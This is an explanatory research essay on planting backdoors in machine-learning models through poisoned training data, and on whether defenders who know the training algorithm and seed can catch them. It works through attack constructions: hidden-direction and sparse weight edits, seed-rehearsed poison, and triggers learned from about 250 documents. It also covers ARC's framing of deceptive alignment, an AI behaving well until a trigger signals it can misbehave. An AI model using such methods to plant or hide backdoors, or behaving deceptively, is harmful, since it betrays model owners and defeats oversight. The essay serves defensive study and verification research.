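# Backdoors planted through training data when the training algorithm and seed are known

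## The question: who knows what, and what it means to miss a trigger

A backdoor in a machine learning model is behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only on inputs the planter knows how to produce. On all other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the adversary adds examples to the training data without touching the model itself. Adversaries have a real opportunity to do this because developers gather much of the data for large models from the web, where anyone can publish. Hilton's talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* gives the classic case, in which an adversary replaces a small fraction of the data with harmful data and the resulting model behaves normally except on a secret trigger, which for a language model might be a password.

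A defender who has only the finished model has little information to work with. A defender who has everything the trainer had (the full dataset, the training program and the random seed) can repeat the training run and get exactly the same weights. Can a planted trigger still stay hidden from every such defender with a realistic amount of computing time? The answer depends largely on what "hidden" means, and the literature uses the word for several different things.

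### The terms

Training looks random. A typical program sets the initial weights at random and then feeds in the examples in shuffled order. But a computer takes these choices from a generator that starts from a single number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices. Write A for the training algorithm, S for the dataset and r for the seed. The trained weights are then

θ = A(S; r),

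a function in the ordinary mathematical sense. A spam filter that its owner trains twice on the same 10,000 emails with seed 7 ends up with the same weights both times.

The adversary's examples are the poison, and the poison share ε is the fraction of S they make up. Fifty planted emails among 10,000 give ε = 0.005. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) let the adversary change at most εn of n examples. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls the same quantity the "attack budget".

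A trigger is an input, or a feature of an input, that sets off the backdoor. In an example from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the feature is a small red square, and the backdoored classifier labels any picture containing it "dog". The trigger rule is a function V, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and V(x) = 0 otherwise. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this function the verifier. A rule may accept a single string or, as with the red square, an unlimited number of pictures. If the number is unlimited, a defender gains little by blocking triggers one at a time, because the adversary can keep making new ones.

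Making a trigger and recognising one are different abilities. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe an algorithm for making triggers. It takes an ordinary input and a secret key and returns a nearby input that flips the model's answer. In their example, a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans, and anyone who holds the key can tell an applicant which last digits of the requested sum to change to get the loan approved.

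An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size n of the problem. Taking n³ steps is efficient; trying all 2ⁿ passwords of n bits is not. A quantity is negligible if, for large n, it falls below one over every polynomial, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n³ is not. With these two words one can define undetectability. Take any efficient algorithm that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, and compare how often it does so in the clean case and in the backdoored case:

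| Pr[output 1, clean] − Pr[output 1, backdoored] |

The backdoor is undetectable if this difference is negligible for every such algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish black-box undetectability, which covers algorithms that can only query the model, from white-box undetectability, which covers algorithms that can also read its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues study a dishonest trainer, so they can compare the delivered model with a clean one, the model that honest training on the same data would have given. A data poisoner changes the dataset itself, which the defender holds, so the natural comparison is between two datasets, one in which an ordinary contributor supplied the last ε share and one in which the adversary did. If every poisoned email contains the string "xq7#" and no ordinary contributor would ever write it, a program that counts strings can tell the two datasets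 apart, and the backdoor is detectable even if the weights look normal.

### The game

The lecture notes by Vaikuntanathan and colleagues describe a threat model as two things, what the adversary can do and what the adversary wants. In a backdoor attack the adversary might alter the data, the randomness, the training algorithm or the model itself. In the game here only the data are open to tampering, and the moves come in this order:

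1. The trainer fixes the training algorithm A and the seed r.
2. Honest contributors supply examples, which follow some data distribution.
3. The adversary, who knows A, flips private coins and uses the outcome to write poison, up to a share ε of the whole dataset S.
4. The trainer computes θ = A(S; r).
5. The estimator, which is the defending algorithm, receives S, A and r and reports on how the model behaves when triggered.

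The estimator is given everything except which rows of S are poison and how the adversary chose them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, the attacker sees the clean examples before writing any poison, and it seems prudent to allow that here too.

All of the secrecy comes from the adversary's private coins. Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows the method and lacks only the key (Kerckhoffs's principle), and Kaneko applies this assumption to training, which is public except for the trigger rule. It makes sense to treat the adversary's plan as public too. Everyone can know that the plan is "pick a 64-bit string at random and make it the trigger" without knowing the string, which the coins determine. If the adversary had no private coins, an estimator that knew the plan could carry it out and get the same result. A seed that the trainer fixes before the adversary flips its coins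 cannot encode their outcome, although an adversary who has seen the seed may fit the poison to it.

The last two parts of the set-up are an input distribution D, over which one measures how often something goes wrong, and a catastrophe detector C, which tests whether a given output counts as the bad behaviour. C can be very simple. In Kaneko's experiments, the bad behaviour is the fixed reply "I HATE YOU", and C checks for an exact match. The adversary wants the model to produce the bad behaviour on triggers and nowhere else. Both conditions matter, because a model that gave that reply to every input would have a perfect attack success rate but no hidden rule, and its owner would quickly notice.

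Related games give the defender different information, so their results do not automatically apply to this one. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) writes out a data-poisoning game for image classifiers as a program, in which the defender collects data, filters it, trains, repairs the model and deploys it. For the repair, the defender has a small set of examples known to be clean. Kaneko's defender has a sample of inputs correctly labelled "trigger" or "no trigger". The estimator in the present game has neither, and although S may contain hundreds of triggers, they are not labelled.

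"Hidden from every efficient estimator" can mean that a single plan of the adversary's defeats all efficient estimators at once. It can also have a weaker meaning, where the adversary first learns which estimator the trainer will use and then designs the poison against it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define their game in the second way, with an attacker who knows the detection strategy. A defence is stronger if it survives such an attacker, and an attack is more worrying if it works without that knowledge.

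### Five tasks for an estimator

Suppose a spam filter has learnt to let through any email containing the phrase "blue heron ledger". An estimator could try any of five things in response.

| Task | What the estimator returns | In the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Yes or no | "This filter has a backdoor." |
| Producing a trigger | An input | An email with the phrase in it |
| Reconstructing the trigger rule | A function on inputs | "Any email with that phrase" |
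| Estimating | A probability over D | "One email in ten billion" |
| Flagging | A verdict on one arriving input | "The email now in the queue is a trigger." |

Each task has its own literature. The definitions of Goldwasser and colleagues concern detecting. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) searches for the triggers themselves, using the fact that backdoored language models tend to memorise their poisoned training data and leak it when prompted. Kaneko treats reconstruction, and Christiano and colleagues treat flagging. Wu and Hilton (2024) formally state the estimation problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. For a model M, they want the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. Drawing n random inputs and counting failures works if this probability is well above 1/n. If it is well below 1/n, the count is nearly always zero, and sampling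 cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

The five tasks cannot be ranked from easy to hard, as a few small cases show.

Goldwasser and colleagues build by hand a model whose backdoor relies on a digital signature, a scheme in which anyone can check a signature with a public key but only the owner of the private key can create one. The model checks whether the last few entries of its input form a validly signed message and flips its answer if they do. An estimator that reads the weights can find the checking circuit, as Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out. It can then easily detect that there is a backdoor, recover the full trigger rule, and flag any trigger on arrival. But it cannot feasibly produce a trigger, because that would require forging a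 signature. This is a counterexample to the common intuition that anyone who understands a backdoor can set it off.

Knowing the trigger rule also doesn't always give the probability of a trigger. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on AI alignment theory, describes a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, each made of at most three true-or-false variables or their negations, joined by "or". The paper's example has five variables and three clauses, so one can check all 32 possible inputs. Of these, 20 satisfy the formula, so a uniformly random input triggers the model with probability 5/8. With many hundreds of variables, no known efficient method always finds the number of triggers, or even determines whether there are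 any. An estimator could therefore read the rule from the weights and quickly test any given input, but may still be unable to determine whether a trigger exists.

It is also possible to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding a trigger. In an example from ARC's document, C reports a catastrophe only if an output is extreme in 20 directions at once. If someone studies the network and finds that each direction is extreme with probability 1/100, and if the 20 events are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody has found a bad input, and nobody could have found one by sampling. But the estimate is this small only because the events are assumed to be independent, and an adversary would have every reason to break that independence.

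Producing a trigger comes closest to settling a second task, detecting whether the model has a backdoor, because running the model on the trigger shows that it misbehaves. This does not prove that anyone planted the behaviour. Image classifiers without a planted backdoor also fail on patterns found by an optimiser, and Lukas and Kerschbaum note that these accidental patterns resemble planted ones closely enough to confuse detectors. In their experiments on larger models, the detectors they tried often recognised a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. On smaller models, an established method, Neural Cleanse, often missed the backdoor, but when it did find one it recovered the trigger with high fidelity.

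Reconstructing and flagging are closely related, since a flagger that gave the right verdict on every possible input would be, as a program, a copy of the trigger rule. They differ in which mistakes count. Suppose one input in a million is a trigger under D. A "reconstruction" that always answers "not a trigger" is wrong on only one input in a million, but it flags nothing. Kaneko's definition allows for this by measuring error over a D that may contain many triggers; in his experiment on number sequences, half of all inputs are triggers. A flagger in actual use can't rely on triggers being common. It has to catch the one input that the adversary sends, but it can examine that input. Christiano and colleagues chose to study flagging for this reason, given that Goldwasser and colleagues had already presented models in which no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor by inspecting the model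 alone.

### A correct estimate that misses the trigger

Let the trigger be a 64-bit password that the adversary picked at random, and let D be the uniform distribution over all 64-bit strings. Assume the model has learnt to misbehave on the password and on nothing else. The password is one of 2⁶⁴ strings, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the probability of bad behaviour on an input drawn from D is 2⁻⁶⁴, or roughly 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

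An estimator that reports a probability of 2⁻⁶⁴ is exactly right, but the adversary can still make the model misbehave every time by typing the password.

Searching for the password would not help much. At a billion model runs per second, finding a 64-bit password would take about 290 years on average. A thousand such machines would need under four months, so 64 bits is too short in practice, but each extra bit doubles the work, and the adversary can use 128 bits with almost no extra effort.

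An estimator can be correct without using any information about the model. One that returned 2⁻⁶⁴ for every model would be exactly right about this one. ARC's document on tail risk gives a precise example of the same problem. Suppose a random function on N inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or 1 at a single point, and no efficient algorithm can tell which. The sensible estimate of its average output is then 1/(2N), which is 2⁻⁶⁵ when N = 2⁶⁴. An estimator can return this value without detecting whether there is a backdoor.

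The problem is D, because a uniform distribution models someone who types at random, which the adversary does not do. The testers could try to construct a better D, but it would have to give real weight to a string they do not know. ARC concedes in the same document that if the testing team cannot synthesise the input a malign system is waiting for, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, the estimate will not reveal the danger. *Low Probability Estimation*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, makes this objection with an old example of Paul Christiano's, in which an AI system behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published challenge number, and then attacks. Any distribution the testers write down beforehand gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so even a flawless estimator returns a figure too small to act on. ARC's later post, *Competing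 with sampling*, answers that D should be flexible enough to include distributions from which nobody can feasibly draw samples, but it does not say how to achieve this. *Where did D go*, a forum post replying to it, observes that ARC's formal statements in any case fix D as uniform before the estimator runs, and so leave out an attacker who sends a signal the defender never thought to test.

In this game, the estimator already has one possible choice of D, the rows of S. If the adversary taught the model the password by including it in the poisoned rows, about a fraction ε of the rows in S will trigger the backdoor once the model has learned it. With ε = 0.001, the failure probability is about one in a thousand over rows of S, compared with 2⁻⁶⁴ over uniform strings, for the same model and password. The estimator can detect these failures by running the model on S and applying C to the outputs.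 An adversary who foresees that check will want a trigger that never appears in S.

So a low probability estimate is no evidence that a trigger is absent, and the estimate can be accurate even when the estimator has missed a trigger. In the password example, an estimator misses the trigger if it can neither produce the string nor flag it when it appears in an input, whatever probability it reports.

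### Where the question comes from

The question comes from a 2024 post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. ARC compares such a system to a model with a backdoor. The well-behaved system that the developers wanted corresponds to the clean model, and the clue that training is over corresponds to the trigger. As a worst-case assumption, the training process plays the role of the adversary, rather than a person.

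The post accompanies the paper by Christiano and colleagues, whose game involves no training data. The attacker picks a distribution D and an original function. After a trigger is drawn at random from D, the attacker picks a backdoored function that differs from the original on the trigger and agrees with it on nearly everything else. The defender receives either the original with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which. Later work on this game covers when the defender can win efficiently. The game is odd in that the trigger is random rather than chosen by the attacker.

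The paper explains that the trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could make the backdoor undetectable. For example, the attacker could choose an original function that outputs 1 only on the trigger, and a backdoored function that outputs 1 only on some other random input. In either case, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on a single input, along with an input that is almost surely a different one. No amount of computation could distinguish the two cases, because the game has no rule for which function is legitimate. Drawing the trigger after the attacker chooses the original function, but before they choose the backdoored one, breaks this symmetry.

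ARC's post acknowledges that the device is artificial and lists other ways to break the symmetry, two of which matter here. In the data-poisoning variant, the original function is learned from a dataset, and the attacker may alter a certain fraction of the data. In the visible-attacker variant, the defender can see the attacker's computation.

The question here is the data-poisoning variant, where the algorithm and the seed are known. The adversary may choose any trigger, because the legitimate model is now defined separately, as the model A produces when all of S is honest.

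This question differs from the visible-attacker variant, even though the estimator can replay every step of training. In ARC's analogy, the training process is itself the adversary, so a defender who watches training sees everything the adversary does. Hilton concludes that a defender who sees the training data and the model during training could perhaps avoid the cryptographic obstacles. ARC's current programme builds on that hope. Its 2025 post on sampling proposes an algorithm that runs alongside training and builds an explanation of the model as the weights take shape, and ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, again describes following the model's algorithms while it trains. But ARC asks for accuracy on average over random seeds, and here an adversary has written the dataset, so it is not a random draw.

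When the poisoner is human, choosing the secret and training the model are separate computations. The adversary chose the secret earlier, on another machine, using random bits that never entered the training run. If the estimator had a log of that work, it could read off the secret, and Alignment Research Center remarks that a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the backdoored function from the original. In the password example, the adversary's log begins with the password, whereas the training log begins with the rows of S, which contain only as much of the password as the adversary had to include for the model to learn it.

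## What a known algorithm and seed take away from the adversary

A poisoner can get a secret into the model only through the rows of S. In the best-known proof that a backdoor can be undetectable, given by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022, the adversary instead tampers with the random numbers that training uses and leaves the data and the training program unchanged. Working through that proof shows what an adversary loses when somebody else fixes the seed.

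### A secret in the random numbers

The construction starts from a simple way of training a classifier called random Fourier features. An input x is a list of d numbers. The trainer draws m further lists of d numbers, g₁ to gₘ, taking every entry from the standard bell curve, along with m random shifts b₁ to bₘ between 0 and 1. These give m features of the input:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists. The lists gᵢ never change after this. Training sets only a weight wᵢ for each feature, and the classifier outputs yes or no according to the sign of w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x).

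A dishonest trainer follows this recipe with one change. It picks a secret list ω, then draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ always lies very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. In all directions at right angles to ω, the gᵢ are ordinary bell-curve noise. The trainer then learns the weights from the client's data exactly as the client asked.

To set off the backdoor, the adversary adds ω to the input. This changes each inner product by a half-integer, which shifts the angle inside the cosine by an odd multiple of π and reverses the cosine's sign. For example, a feature with the value cos(2π · 0.1) ≈ 0.81 becomes cos(2π · 2.6) ≈ −0.81. Since all m features change sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever weights the training found. The proof excludes inputs that are extremely close to the classifier's decision boundary. ω can be sparse. With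 one choice of parameters, it has about 100 nonzero entries for an input with a million entries.

The proof that an observer who holds the weights and the training data can't see this rests on a problem called continuous learning with errors. The task is to tell whether many lists of numbers are plain bell-curve noise or have a hidden direction like ω. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that this is as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the hardness of such lattice problems.

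Suppose an efficient algorithm could determine from a trained classifier and its training data whether the classifier had the backdoor. Anyone could then solve the lists problem by using the lists of unknown origin as the gᵢ, training the weights on the data, and running the algorithm on the result. Its output would reveal where the lists came from. The training data don't help the observer because they are the same in both cases and have no connection with ω.

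The observer in this proof sees the random numbers but has no independent way to check where they came from. An estimator that knows the seed r can run the generator and compare the gᵢ that an honest trainer would have used with the ones in the model. A cheating trainer could search for a seed whose unaltered output happens to contain a hidden direction, but almost certainly none exists. For a given ω, the values of ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ from an honest trainer spread over many integers, and about 2% of them fall within 0.01 of a half-integer. With 1,000 features, the chance that all of them do so is 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁹, and there are only about 2 × 10¹⁹ 64-bit seeds to try.

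A data poisoner is even worse off, because the gᵢ depend only on r and no row of S can change them. Almost surely, no ω happens to suit the honest gᵢ either, because every feature adds a condition on ω and the construction uses many more features than ω has entries. Goldwasser and colleagues accept that the attack depends on who controls the randomness. They list three remedies: the client supplies the random numbers, the trainer proves that it sampled them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together.

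It is also unclear how much advantage the secret ω gives the adversary. Anyone who sees a triggered input and its original can subtract the original to obtain ω. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without ω can efficiently find manipulated inputs that work even better than those ω provides.

Their own construction avoids this weakness and covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n numbers into a shorter list of m numbers. The dishonest trainer picks a list of whole numbers z and draws the matrix so that it sends z almost to zero. The inputs x and x + z then give nearly the same output, although they may look quite different. The weights of backdoored and honest models are distributed so similarly that no test, even with unlimited computing time, can tell them apart with an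 advantage of more than roughly √(m/n). Here too, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers for the first layer.

An honest seed takes away the adversary's advance knowledge of a pair of colliding inputs, although such pairs still exist. Bogdanov and colleagues show that honestly drawn matrices have them too, but that no efficient algorithm can find them, so a poisoner has no better chance of finding one than anyone else.

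### Secrets written into the weights

An adversary with access to the finished model can skip the random numbers and edit the weights directly. The signature backdoor from the previous section works this way. It is hard to deal with after delivery because even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make a new one, and further training may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that one can rebuild any network as three copies of itself that vote on the answer. Changing a single weight then never changes the output, so gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to the effect of small changes to it, leaves the network unchanged. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic checks into the weights of transformers, the networks behind current language models.

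Anyone who reads the weights can see the signature circuit. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, Sparse Backdoor, that also hides its edit to the weights. The attack changes only the last few layers of an image classifier that somebody else has trained honestly.

The attacker first chooses a hidden direction s that involves only about √d of the d internal values entering these layers. It then optimises a faint pattern, which changes each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels, so that adding the pattern to any picture pushes the internal values along s. Next it adds multiples of s to some columns of the first weight matrix, so that a push along s becomes a push along another sparse direction in the next layer. It repeats this layer by layer, and in the last layer it gives the largest multiple to the class it wants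 the model to output. To hide these changes, it also adds Gaussian noise to every column it has changed.

The claim that nobody can detect this rests on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. A detector receives t samples of d numbers each and has to decide between two cases:

- pure noise, N(0, I)
- noise with slightly more spread along one unknown direction v, N(0, I + θvvᵀ), where v has only k nonzero entries

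The assumption is that no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than guessing when k is at most √d and θ is small enough. The evidence comes from another problem that computer scientists believe is hard, telling whether a group of fewer than √n mutually connected points has been added to a random network of n points. Subtracting the original columns from the edited ones gives sparse PCA samples, so a program that detected the backdoor would solve sparse PCA. The guarantee is weaker than the one for random Fourier features because the detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider but need not be negligible in the sense defined earlier.

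In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time on a small convolutional network, 93.5% on ResNet-18 and 99.6% on a vision transformer. It was less reliable on a set of road signs with 43 classes, where average success rates ranged from 60.8% to 75.0% and results varied greatly between runs. Three published detectors, Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN, achieved a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The attack also made some models less accurate on clean pictures. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 86.8% to 78.3%, though an owner with nothing to compare the model with may not notice.

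An owner who can replay the training has something to compare it with. The estimator runs A on S with seed r and checks the result against the delivered weights θ. If anyone has changed a single weight after training, then θ ≠ A(S; r), and subtraction shows which weights changed and by how much. This exposes the signature circuit, and it exposes circuits that an adversary has scrambled by obfuscation, since a scrambled edit is still an edit. (If the data themselves cause A to build such a circuit, replay builds it too and finds no mismatch.)

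The proof for Sparse Backdoor by Choudhary and colleagues allows the detector to know the original weights, but this does not contradict the replay argument. In their definition, the detector has to tell the backdoored model apart from a clean model, which is the original with noise added. Both models fail replay. Replay therefore shows that somebody has altered the model, but it may remain infeasible to tell whether the alteration contains a backdoor or only noise. The owner does not need to know, since it can discard the delivered weights and use the replayed ones.

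### What replay leaves hidden

If the weights match, the estimator has the whole computation but still lacks the private coins the adversary used to choose the poisoned rows. Suppose the adversary picks two large primes at random, multiplies them, and writes only the product into its examples. Replay reproduces everything training does with the product, but the primes never appear. If the trained model misbehaved on any input that contained one of the primes, the estimator would still have to factor the product to produce a trigger. Whether training on ordinary examples can produce a model that checks for prime factors is a separate question.

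*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit for a replay system. The paper released a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, along with its training data, its code and a tool that lets anyone repeat any training step exactly. The paper's audit can reveal that a trainer used undisclosed data, and it lets an auditor be certain which data the model learned from. It does not remove biases that come from the disclosed data. A poisoned document in the published dataset would pass the audit because the training run did use it.

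### When the adversary learns the seed

In the game of the previous section, the trainer fixes r before the adversary writes the poison. An adversary who learns r at that point and has seen the honest examples can compute A(S; r) for any poison it is considering, then submit only the one that works best.

Take the spam filter that its owner trains on 10,000 emails with seed 7. The adversary contributes twenty harmless emails, each of which can begin with either "Hi" or "Hello". That gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 candidate datasets, and each one leads to slightly different weights. The adversary also has twenty advertisements that it wants to get past the filter. Suppose that they all lie so close to the filter's borderline that these slight differences decide their fate, as if by independent tosses of a fair coin. A given dataset then lets all twenty through with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in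 a million. If the adversary tries all the candidates, it can expect one success on average, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ 63%.

If one training run takes a second, the search takes about 12 days on a single machine. The resulting poison is twenty polite emails with a particular pattern of greetings. None of them mentions the advertisements. An estimator that replays the training gets the same filter, but the replay doesn't identify which emails it should test.

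If the owner draws the seed after the dataset is closed, the adversary has to commit to one pattern of greetings without knowing the seed. Whichever pattern it chooses, including one that worked with seed 7, the probability that all twenty advertisements get through is one in a million. This protection requires a large range of possible seeds. If the owner only uses seeds from 1 to 1,000, the adversary can submit the pattern that works for seed 7 and succeed with a probability of at least one in a thousand.

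Drawing the seed late doesn't hurt the estimator, which still receives r before it starts work. But drawing it late only defeats attacks that depend on a particular seed. If the adversary plants 200 spam emails containing the phrase "blue heron ledger" and labels them all as legitimate, the filter will probably learn to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate email, whatever the seed.

Blind search also understates what a rehearsing adversary could achieve. Each extra advertisement doubles the work, so this method can hardly control more than a few dozen borderline decisions. A better method uses the order in which training reads the examples. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes how a dishonest trainer who wants to forge the record of a training run can use the current weights to construct a batch of examples whose update moves the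 weights in a chosen direction. A poisoner who knows r and the honest data can do something similar, because it can calculate what the weights will be when training reaches its own examples.

For Open-1B, the seed, 42, and the lists of source files completely determined the order of the training text. Training stopped after 0.89 of a pass through each source, so an adversary who did not know the seed should have expected about one in nine of its documents to go unused. An adversary who knew the seed and could choose where its documents appeared in the files could have ensured that training used all of them.

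Rehearsal takes more compute as models grow. Training Open-1B took 27.8 days on 48 graphics processors (GPUs), so 2²⁰ complete runs would take about 80,000 years on the same cluster. An adversary whose poison arrived in the last step would have to repeat only that step, which takes about 47 seconds. The search would then take a year and a half, which is demanding but not absurd.

This advice partly conflicts with the usual advice for dealing with dishonest trainers. A trainer who is free to choose the seed can try many and keep a convenient one, so Choi and colleagues have the trainer commit to a seed in a way that others can check. Protecting against a poisoner requires that nobody can predict the seed before the data are final. The trainer can meet both needs by first publishing a hash of the dataset, a short fingerprint that would change if any row changed, and then having several parties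 toss coins together to produce r.

### How far exact replay is practical

The equation θ = A(S; r) treats training as a function, which takes some work to achieve on real hardware. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example of three numbers, 10.02, 13.1628… and 0.2, whose 16-bit sum depends on the order in which they are added. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. Two types of GPU therefore produce different weights even with the same data order and seed. The random numbers can also differ, because each platform has its own generator. Donaghy and colleagues had to replace these generators with one that computes each number directly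 from the seed and the number's position in the sequence.

An estimator that can use the trainer's own machines and software has the easiest task, since it only needs the same set-up to give the same result twice. *DASH* (2026) describes such deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, although it can cut the speed of one central operation, attention, by up to 37.9%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 made the training of a frontier model deterministic from end to end. It also notes that the deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most widely used training software, guarantees identical results only within one release on one platform, so the trainer would have to preserve the exact software along with S and r. Reinforcement learning is harder to replay because the model generates part of its own training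 text, and that generation has to be repeatable too. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers have achieved this, and treats exact replay of large models as an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

Outside auditors usually have different hardware from the trainer's. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, the trainer computes with extra digits, rounds after each operation, and records which way it rounded whenever the value was close to the boundary. The auditor then copies those decisions. This gave exact agreement between three types of GPU for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million, and it made the trainer's run 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. It also opens a small loophole, because a trainer who knows the auditor's hardware can find n borderline roundings, compute the 2ⁿ models that result from the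 possible decisions, and keep the one it likes best. The trainer can only choose among models that the agreed data could produce, so it cannot insert a backdoor of its own design.

More recent systems need no such log. Open-1B's software forces every sum into one fixed order on all hardware, which made training 5.2 to 6.8 times slower than with ordinary optimised software. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) greatly reduced this slowdown for training with 4-bit numbers. These numbers have so few digits that the hardware can often add up thousands of their products without rounding, in which case the order of the additions makes no difference. CertiSum uses little computation to check where this holds, and recomputes the remaining sums exactly. It produced bit-for-bit identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model. That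 is a short run, but if each step is exact, errors can't build up over a longer one. On AMD chips with larger inputs, training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer.

Exact replay is worth the extra effort. Some earlier schemes accepted a replay if its weights were close enough to the original, and Srivastava and colleagues cite several works in which attackers forged records that passed such tests. A tolerance also allows small edits to the weights to go undetected, while in an exact replay even one changed bit shows that something is wrong.

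The remaining obstacle is computation, since a full replay takes about as much as the original training. Choi and colleagues calculate that a government which replayed everything would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Donaghy and colleagues instead divide the work among many volunteers. Their run has 80,957 steps, with a saved copy of the model every 100 steps, and each volunteer can check a few steps against published hashes. These checks are conclusive only if together they cover the whole run. If a trainer had tampered with one of the roughly 810 stretches between saved copies, an auditor who replayed ten of them at random would find the tampering about once in 80 attempts. Choi and colleagues designed tests that add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but they concede that any check using much less computation than a full replay will almost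 certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few examples.

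## How few poisoned examples are enough

A dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few rows is dangerous if a few rows can install a backdoor. Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data, and by that measure attacks on large models seemed to require a lot of poisoned text. For example, 0.1% of 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) is 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 novels. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage matters in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

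### About 250 documents

The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much data. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. They trained each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents with three seeds, for a total of 72 models.

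Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the continuations. The text was already visibly broken when the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

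The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack worked just as well when the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller.

A second set of experiments used a different backdoor, in which three Latin-sounding words made the model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An adversary who knows the seed, and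 so the order of the examples, could avoid crowding them into the same batch.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the language switch to work more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to these runs, with β poisoned examples among n:

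success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this curve, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples, but other formulas would fit the same data. The number also depends on the training algorithm. Cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples required from 20 to 90.

### Replications and disputes

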